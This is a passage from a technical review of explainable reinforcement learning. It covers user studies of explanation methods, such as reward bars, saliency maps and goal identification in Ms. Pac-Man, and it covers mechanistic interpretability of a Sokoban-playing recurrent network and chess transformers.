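Reward bars and saliency maps each contain information that the other lacks. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw both wrote the best descriptions of the agent, but at three of the 14 decision points they made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At one of these points, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant who saw both explanations tried to account for the agent's health, which objects were friendly and how much health the enemies had, and chose the wrong target.

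The group with both explanations was also slow. Compared with the control group, it took more extra time at every decision point than the bars-only and maps-only groups combined. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the rest. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Septon and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars. After screening, 127 participants remained for a motorway simulation and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man, divided into four groups. One group watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and another watched clips chosen at random. The other two saw still images chosen in the same ways, with reward bars underneath. Participants said which of two rewards an agent preferred, or that it was indifferent between them.

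Reward bars improved people's answers in both settings (p < 0.02 for each comparison on the motorway and p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS clips led to better answers than random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). When people had the bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

There is only weak evidence for Septon and colleagues' suggestion that combining the bars with HIGHLIGHTS still helped when an agent's preferences were close. One car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preference correctly 55 per cent of the time with both methods, 44 per cent with bars on random moments, 26 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18 per cent with random clips. The first two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so the benefit of adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars is uncertain. The evidence is weaker still for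 a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills. People scored 31 per cent with both methods and 30 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS alone, while guessing among the three possible answers would give 33 per cent.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Huber and three co-authors combined HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps added little to people's understanding, possibly because details are hard to make out in a moving video. Septon and colleagues therefore put their bars on still images, so their groups with and without bars differed in format as well as content.

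*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of explaining an agent that steers towards a goal while an attacker tries to force it into danger: estimates of reward and risk at particular moments, a graph of the whole policy, and the graph with the estimates added. Ninety people saw each explanation, 30 for each of three ways of protecting the agent. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it acted as it did and whether it would succeed. They also chose the safer of two agents, one protected and one not.

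| Correct answers | Estimates only | Graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about unprotected agents | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Questions about protected agents | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Choice of the safer agent | 70.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph. Adding the estimates made no difference for unprotected agents. For protected agents, it led to ten more correct answers out of 270. That difference could easily be chance, although Shefin and colleagues take it as confirmation that the combination works better. Slightly fewer people chose the safer agent with both the graph and the estimates than with the graph alone.

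### When the explanation contains the answer

People gained most when the explanation more or less displayed the answer. Singh and colleagues' pictures showed the missing object in its place. Septon and colleagues asked which reward mattered more to an agent and gave people a chart of its expected rewards. Shefin and colleagues had already shown participants a video of the unprotected agent failing under attack and another of the protected agent succeeding, before asking which was safer. (With one of the three safety methods, only 12 of the 30 people who had the estimates alone chose the protected agent, so even a strong hint may not be enough.)

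Something similar may have raised the description scores in Anderson and colleagues' study. One of the four main concepts in the marking scheme was that the agent maximises its score. The tutorial had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this concept had seen the bars.

These gains are still real, because an explanation is supposed to convey information. A picture of a missing object is useful to an engineer who has to find it. But a person who understands an agent should also be able to answer questions that the explanation doesn't directly address. Anderson and colleagues' prediction task is a stricter test of this, because people predicted each move before they saw the explanation for it. Explanations gave no consistent benefit in that task.

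Weak controls make the comparisons harder to interpret. A group given no explanation has less information, so its lower score doesn't show that the particular method was needed. Two explanations can also differ in more than one way. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one group could inspect causal graphs but couldn't go back to earlier states. The other could go back and see how much each input contributed to the action, but had no graphs. A difference between these groups could come from the graphs or from the chance to look back.

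The participants were mostly students and crowd workers with only a small payment at stake. Septon and colleagues paid $3 plus a bonus for correct answers. They excluded 37 of the 164 people recruited for the motorway study for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. An operator who works with one agent every day would have far longer to learn its behaviour and much more to lose by misjudging it.

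Many groups had only about 30 people, which is enough to detect large effects but not moderate ones. If half of one group answers a yes-or-no question correctly, a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if about 83 per cent or more of the other group does. Several of the explanations found to have "added nothing" may therefore have had a modest benefit or done modest harm.

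The games in these studies were simple, often by design. Anderson and colleagues built theirs so that every participant would face the same 14 decisions, and they warn that the results may not hold in more complex games. Even in this simple game, the same explanation helped participants at one decision and hindered them at another, and an average over all 14 would have hidden both effects.

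## Can people tell whether an explanation has informed them?

In the experiments on prediction and choice, people answered questions that had right answers. Many other studies rely on people's own judgments of whether an explanation helped them. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations generated by a language model raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding and trust.

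People's ratings of an explanation are subjective measures, because they record how people feel about it. Objective measures record what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action. Ratings can replace a test only if the people who feel informed are usually the ones who answer correctly.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used both kinds of measure in one experiment. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with its own reward function:

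- eat dots: +1 for each dot
- eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill, and for each ghost eaten while it is blue
- survive: +0.5 for each time step alive
- lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive

Each of 100 people recruited online answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision, and people chose which of four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

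| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training video | The agent acting in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
| Reward summary | The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, as a chart and in words | 34.9% |
| Next action | A description in words of what the agent would do next | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

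With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually produce a score between 21 and 29 per cent, so the last two scores are no evidence that people learned anything. The video clearly helped. Forty-four people got at least three of their four video questions right, whereas about five would be expected to do so by guessing.

The two most successful explanations both concern the agent's future, which suits a question about long-term goals. Towers and colleagues had also developed both methods, and the reward summary is based on their temporal reward decomposition.

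Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the reward summary, people were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30 per cent, so the summary ranked second largely because of that one clue.

With the next-action descriptions, people did best on the surviving agent, at 46.5 per cent. However, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, when it was the correct choice for only 100, and they chose it for about a third of the agents with other goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots rather than die.

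With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks associate different parts of the screen with the same goal, so a person who reads the map sensibly still reaches the wrong conclusion. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest, because if everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴).

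Even with the video, people confused agents whose goals called for similar play. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5 per cent of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunter about as often as they identified it correctly.

### Confident and wrong

People also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table groups the two lowest ratings as "unconfident" and the two highest as "confident".

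| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Answers given confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 38% | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Reward summary | 35% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Next action | 33% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| Saliency map | 18% | 25% | 24% | 47% |

With the video, confidence was a useful sign that an answer was right. Across the other three explanations, people were right 29 per cent of the time when they were confident and 28 per cent when they weren't.

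With three of the four explanations Towers and colleagues tested, people were hardly more accurate when they felt sure, which suggests they couldn't tell when they had understood. Towers and colleagues also describe people as overconfident, meaning more confident than their accuracy warrants. A five-point scale can't quite show this, because "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right.

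The overall ratings also matched accuracy poorly. People rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, from 1 to 5. The video averaged 3.56 and the next-action description 3.50, although people answered nearly twice as many questions correctly with the video. The reward summary was rated lowest for understanding (3.01) and ease (2.61), despite having the second-highest accuracy.

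Some of this mismatch may come from the study's design. Each person answered four questions per explanation, so their score depended heavily on luck, which would hide a real link between ratings and understanding. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. More careful readers might have scored higher and judged their own understanding more accurately.

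### Do ratings ever track understanding?

Other studies have found the same gap when the explanations differed only in format. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), 231 people predicted what a simulated self-driving car would do on a motorway. The car's policy was a decision tree, which the researchers presented as a tree, as text or as a program. People rated text as more usable than the tree (p < 0.05) but predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree (p < 0.001).

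People can also learn from an explanation without feeling better informed. Huber and colleagues asked participants which objects mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. People who saw the team's own counterfactual screens scored an average of 1.65 out of 3, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no counterfactuals. They were no more satisfied, however. In the motorway study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. Towers and colleagues cite both experiments as cases of high confidence with poor performance, but the results show more clearly that people's ratings may not reflect a real improvement.

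An explanation with no content can satisfy people as much as a useful one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to claim a US state pension. After each practice question, one group got a reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group got a "placebic" explanation, which said only that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefit in the long run. In a later test without help, the first group's answers were off by 2.52 years on average and the placebic group's by 3.05. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI.

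The same experiment also offers evidence in favour of ratings. People who made smaller errors tended to say that the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39 between rating and error) and that the explanations had helped (r = −0.32). But they had seen their error after every test question before giving these ratings, so they may have been reporting their scores rather than judging their own understanding.

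*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that self-reports can be informative. It introduces a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels. In the study, 200 people predicted whether a program would classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. In a statistical model that held trust and other factors fixed, people who found the program more predictable predicted it somewhat better (p = 0.01). Higher trust was associated with worse predictions.

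However, the plain correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, so a person's rating alone is almost useless for judging how well they can predict the program. People found the program more predictable when they saw highlighted words than when they saw the same information in bar charts, but their predictions were no better. Making the program more random worsened predictions, but people didn't find it any less predictable.

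Part of the reason may be that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people felt they understood less after they had to apply their understanding. Easy-to-read explanations may encourage the illusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but did badly on questions about what was left out.

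Explanations can make self-judgement better or worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It contrasts this with research in which explanations that made clear how the model's reasoning differed from a person's improved people's judgement of their own abilities.

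### Tests with right answers

User studies are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers included one. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do, and they compare several ways of measuring this.

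| Measure | What it can show | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether a person can work out what the agent will do now | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about plans that take hundreds of steps |
| Goal | Whether a person knows what the agent is working towards overall | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Whether a person can follow the agent's plan for the next few steps | Nobody has an agreed way to determine the true sub-goal |
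| Counterfactual policy | Whether a person knows what change to the state would alter the action | Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computation |
| Time taken | How much effort an explanation demands | Very noisy |
| Team performance | Whether a person and an agent achieve more together, or get in each other's way less | A team may do well without explanations, and conflicts are hard to measure |

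The two faulty agents in the Treasure Grid show why the choice of question matters. Both step left from column 2, so a person can predict that move without knowing which fault the agent has. A counterfactual question about how far right the agent must start before it heads for the large treasure would be more revealing, because the answer is column 3 for the short-sighted agent and column 4 for the one trained with clipped rewards.

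Each test also rules out some explanations. If the question is about the agent's next action, the explanation can't mention that action without giving the answer away. Questions about the agent's goal have another weakness, because answers are marked against the reward function used in training, which the agent may not have learned to pursue well. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes made poor moves for their assigned goals.

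Answering speed is hard to interpret because a quick answer may come from a clear explanation or from a careless reader. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate overall (r = 0.33).

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. The Ms. Pac-Man study had a next-action baseline but not a no-explanation one, so it can't show how often people would have identified the goal from the screen alone.

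### Trust in the right places

Satisfaction and trust arguably matter in their own right. People may refuse to use an explanation they find tiresome, however much they would learn from it. Gyevnar and Towers accept this and recommend asking subjective questions alongside objective ones. Schuff and colleagues point to research in which students learned more from active lessons than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Test scores alone wouldn't show a teacher why the students resisted the active lessons. People might also resist the reward summary in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

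More trust, unlike more satisfaction, isn't always better. Suppose a self-driving car handles 95 per cent of dry bends safely but only 60 per cent of icy ones. An explanation that leads passengers to expect 95 per cent everywhere produces more trust than one that leads them to expect 60 per cent on ice, but with the second they know when to take the wheel. Their trust is calibrated, which means it is high where the system does well and low where it does badly.

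To measure calibration, researchers must compare trust with performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) did this with lay people who judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the system's predictions, so they gained nothing by simply reporting more or less trust.

Milani and colleagues warn that a plausible story about an agent's action may increase trust even if it doesn't reflect how the agent made its decision. Even understanding an agent better may not be enough for people to judge how much to trust it. Huber and colleagues' counterfactual screens gave people a better idea of what each Pac-Man agent paid attention to, but didn't make them better at choosing which agent should play for points or for survival.

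## What has reverse-engineering an agent's network recovered?

Researchers who study a network's activations and weights directly have made the most progress with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They have identified the activations that store many of the agent's planned moves and some of the weights that build the plan.

A standard level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board with walls. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for placing a box on a target, and it loses 0.1 for each step.

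The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how a move will change the board. It has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. Each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The network updates channels using kernels, three-by-three tables of weights for calculating a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same kernels at every square. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The channels keep their values from one move to the next, so the network can build on its earlier computation.

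Two research groups trained their own copies of this design, one for 250 million steps and the other for two billion. The copies have different weights, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Playing better with more time

Guez and colleagues argued that the DRC plans, partly because it plays better when it has more time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) let their copy of the DRC process the first board for six extra steps before it moved, which raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra steps. When it played these levels without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

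The agent also delays of its own accord, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Giving the network six extra steps to compute at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as in the original run for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Training seems to have favoured circling because it gives the network time to compute before a push it can't undo.

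Extra time could also help a network that doesn't plan, for example if its rules of thumb take several ticks to settle, and behaviour alone can't rule this out.

### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the other copy. For every square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. The answers depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

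They then trained probes to predict the answers from the 32 activations at a square in one layer. For each answer k, a probe calculates a score

l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly do the planning itself.

A probe might still succeed because future moves are easy to guess from the board. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. They also gave both kinds of probe a three-by-three patch instead of a single square. This helped the board probes a lot but made little difference to the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square at that square. The control is limited because activations can carry information from the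 whole board, while the board probes received at most nine squares.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one that works. These are individual examples, but Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes and measured the probes' accuracy. The accuracy rose over the 15 ticks, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

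### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues altered it. If the weights w_k really pick out the network's own way of representing an answer, adding them to the activations at a square should make the network represent that answer there:

g ← g + w_k

The researchers built two sets of levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The agent has to walk to the boxes in one set and push a box to a target in the other. Each set contained 25 hand-made levels, each in eight rotations and reflections. The researchers added "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction of the long route at its first square. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

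| Layer | Walking: probe directions | Walking: random directions | Pushing: probe directions | Pushing: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions had a higher success rate than the random ones in every case, but the random directions' results varied widely. For walking in the third layer, their success rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five sets, so some random directions must have diverted the agent quite often. The result for pushing in that layer is clearer because the standard deviation was only 5 points.

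These levels were simple, and each had an alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change single moves in difficult standard levels. Altering the predicted direction of a box changed its move as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted success with any of them. Altering the agent's own predicted direction worked much less often, in 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases by the same two measures. One likely reason is that the agent's own route matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, the agent had to cover some distance before it reached any box.

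### Channels that store the path

These experiments show that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how it does so using the copy from the 2024 study, which has 1.29 million weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many stand for a single direction, so they could read the plan without probes. If a "box right" channel has a high value at a square, the agent is going to push a box right from there.

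| Group | What a high value at a square indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | Movement in any of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent is here and will move in the channel's direction | 4 |
| Next action, whole board | The agent's next move, repeated at every square | 4 |
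| Objects | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and the long-term channels cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push, which moves to a short-term channel after the first push is over.

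The box plan also determines where the agent walks. One "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel, shifted up one square, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's square and spread it across the board. The network's final layers turn this move into an action.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and real values was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. Such simple predictions can't capture everything a channel does, but the small gap between the combined-path and unlabelled channels suggests that some unlabelled channels also carry part of the plan.

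### How the weights build and prune a plan

The part of the network that reads in the board only multiplies and adds, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with those of the next stage into one nine-by-nine kernel per channel. These combined kernels start the path by switching on path channels beside boxes, targets and the agent.

Other kernels extend the path. Suppose a "box right" channel is active in column 3 of some row. A push from there takes the box to column 4, so a forward kernel raises the channel's value in column 4. Suppose also that the row has a target in column 8. The last push must start in column 7, and the box gets there by a push from column 6, so a backward kernel raises the value in column 6 and then in column 5. The two segments then join. Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones,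 so the path tends to turn only when it can't continue ahead.

These kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so the network contains part of a model of the game, although its designers never gave it one.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. The extension kernels also carry negative values back along a path, which erases the path. On one 20-by-20 level, the path growing back from the target went up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread from the wall back towards the fork, and the path then grew along the other branch until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network's final route went through the wall.

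Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on moves, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of the plan had faded sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling competition between routes.

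### One box and two equal routes

That competition is easiest to see in a level where a single box sits above and to the left of its target. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good. Taufeeque and colleagues traced what happens:

1. By the second tick, the kernels that read the board have marked parts of both routes. The "box down" and "box right" channels have similar values at the box's square.
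2. Over the next two steps, the straight kernels lengthen the segments from both ends and the turning kernels take them round the corners. Negative values stop them at the target and at obstacles.
3. At the box's square, the two channels compete. Each short-term channel reinforces itself and suppresses the channels for other directions at the same square.
4. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel does. By the end of the second step it has won, and the other route fades.

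Some made-up weights show how such a small bias can break a tie. Let D and R be the values of "box down" and "box right" at the box's square, and suppose that each tick replaces them with

D ← 1.6D − 0.5R

R ← 1.5R − 0.5D,

using the old values on the right-hand side. If both start at 0.50, they become 0.55 and 0.50, then 0.63 and 0.48, then 0.77 and 0.40, then 1.03 and 0.21. The real network also keeps its values within limits, but the principle is the same.

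To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. When routes differ in length, the shorter one usually wins because its two ends meet first.

### Erasing, overwriting and scaling

If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they have stored should make the agent play worse. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the stored values of a group of channels to zero and letting the network recalculate the channels without those values. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

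This test measures how much the network relies on stored information, not how important a channel is overall. The 37 other channels include those for the next action. When the researchers wrote a different move into the whole-board channels, the agent made that move 99.7 per cent of the time. Erasing what those channels had stored presumably does little harm because the network recomputes the next action at every step.

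Overwriting the plan itself also changed the agent's move as intended, in 86.3 per cent of cases with the box-movement channels, about the same as with the 2024 probes (82.5 per cent). With the agent-movement channels, it worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, up from 20.7 per cent with the probes.

In the most ambitious test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to repair a failure by weight steering, which means multiplying chosen weights by a constant. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its planned paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. To keep longer paths from fading, they scaled up the kernels that maintain the stored values, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their detailed results attribute the success to 1.2 and show that at 1.4 the network got stuck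 in a loop on a 40-by-40 level while values elsewhere changed chaotically.

The repair is good evidence for the account, because the researchers used the account to find the fault. However, scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that maintain stored values, so the other channels may matter more than the account implies. The network's final layers also accept only one size of board, so for larger levels the researchers replaced them with a small probe, which chose the same action as the original layers 77.9 per cent of the time.

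Parts of the account also applied to four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, and all four had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards. Most also showed clear competition between directions. The comparison did not cover pruning or the effects of erasing channels.

### What is still missing

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, they can't explain how the network decides to leave one box partway and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen route. About 0.8 million of the 1.29 million weights are in the final layers, which they describe only as reading the next-action channels.

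It is also debatable whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they had not found it holding two plans at once or measuring a plan's value. The path channels do hold alternative routes at once, and the network keeps the stronger one. But a route's strength depends on which route connects first and on biases such as the one towards "down", so strength is at best a rough proxy for expected reward.

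AI systems can now repeat some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans. Without internet access, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did better with probes than with interventions, and they missed that the network plans from both ends. The language models behind the teams may have seen the paper in training, but memory can't fully explain the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19 per cent of the findings.

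### Loops and gradients in other recurrent policies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied other recurrent policies, covering more kinds of network in less detail. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, they trained three types of recurrent network on mazes and simple video games. Each agent attempted the same level repeatedly, keeping its memory between attempts. Once it had adapted, its activations settled into a closed loop.

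To test whether the loops were stable, Li and colleagues disturbed a run slightly and tracked the gap δ between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. They averaged

log(δₜ₊₁ / δₜ)

over many steps. A gap that halves at every step gives −0.69, and one that doubles gives +0.69. The average was generally negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones, so training had made the loops stable.

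An agent that keeps repeating the same maze receives a repeating series of inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that this repetition helps to drive the loop. The loops therefore provide little evidence about the algorithm, since a policy that looked up stored moves could presumably settle into a loop just as well as one that planned.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue from control theory that a recurrent policy's stored activations track how the expected return would change if each part of the state changed slightly. A controller can use this information to choose the best action. However, they trained the networks in their experiments with an extra objective that pushes the activations towards this quantity. The results show that training can instil it, but are weaker evidence that it arises without the extra objective.

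### Sparse features in larger game-players

The DRC was convenient to study because many of its channels are meaningful on their own. In many networks, a single activation takes part in several unrelated computations, so researchers look for more readable features with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, though this practice is disputed.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent can learn which rule applies only by trying a move and seeing whether the game accepts it. One autoencoder feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that is right under one rule and wrong under the other. For each bucket, the researchers found a group of features that were each at least 80 per cent precise and together covered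 every decision to use that bucket. But when any feature in a group was active, the agent chose the matching bucket only 51 per cent of the time on average, because the features' false positives added up. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's actions, so finding features for buckets is not very surprising. Tan and colleagues did not test whether altering the features changed the agent's moves.

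Chess networks are a harder test. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses moves with a transformer. The version studied in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has about 109 million weights, roughly 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which Jenner and colleagues changed Leela's activations one square at a time. In puzzles with a single best line of play, changing the activations on squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move.

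*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a large feature dictionary, with 16,384 features for each layer of Maia-2, a chess transformer trained on human games. It checks the features against 93 labelled chess concepts, because a dictionary can reproduce activations accurately without capturing anything about chess.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested what individual features do in Leela. They replaced its main components with sparse approximations and examined a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave to a different capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers switched it on at the pawn's square, as if a rook were defending it, the probability of the mating move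 fell to 9.3 per cent.

Another feature detects White's own pawns. Switching it off for one pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6 per cent. Removing that pawn from the board had almost the same effect (91.7 per cent), which is strong evidence that the feature represents the pawn's presence. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela had overvalued its defence, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they made another square look vulnerable to a rook, as their explanation required, the probability of the rival capture fell by only about three percentage points.

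Lin and colleagues could not interpret every feature, and some of their labels for tactical features were right only about 70 per cent of the time. They also have to trace a new pathway for each move in each position, whereas the Sokoban agent's kernels have the same function at every square of every level.

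## How reliable are mechanistic accounts themselves?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several methods for interpreting neural networks, including probes and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Mechanistic accounts have the advantage that researchers can test them on the network itself, but some of those tests are easy to pass.

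### Is there an explanation inside the network to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend what they call the explanatory view. They argue that a network that handles unfamiliar inputs well must have learned regularities from its training data, and that these regularities leave structure in the network. By structure they mean something that allows a shorter description. A pendulum's motion has structure, for example, because a formula and a starting position can replace a long list of positions.

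On this view, the steps a network computes already implicitly explain its output, and the researcher's job is to extract that explanation. They argue that each network has only one such ideal explanation, although it may be a store of memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A mechanistic account can therefore be right or wrong about what that explanation is. The project also depends on what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms these networks learn.

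*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the opposing position that every explanation is a surrogate. It uses the word more broadly than for a tree that imitates an agent, to mean any simpler description that answers chosen questions about a network. Someone has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation to allow and the measure of error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest

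L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures the error. Many familiar scores fit this formula. The first row of the table applies the same scheme to distilled trees.

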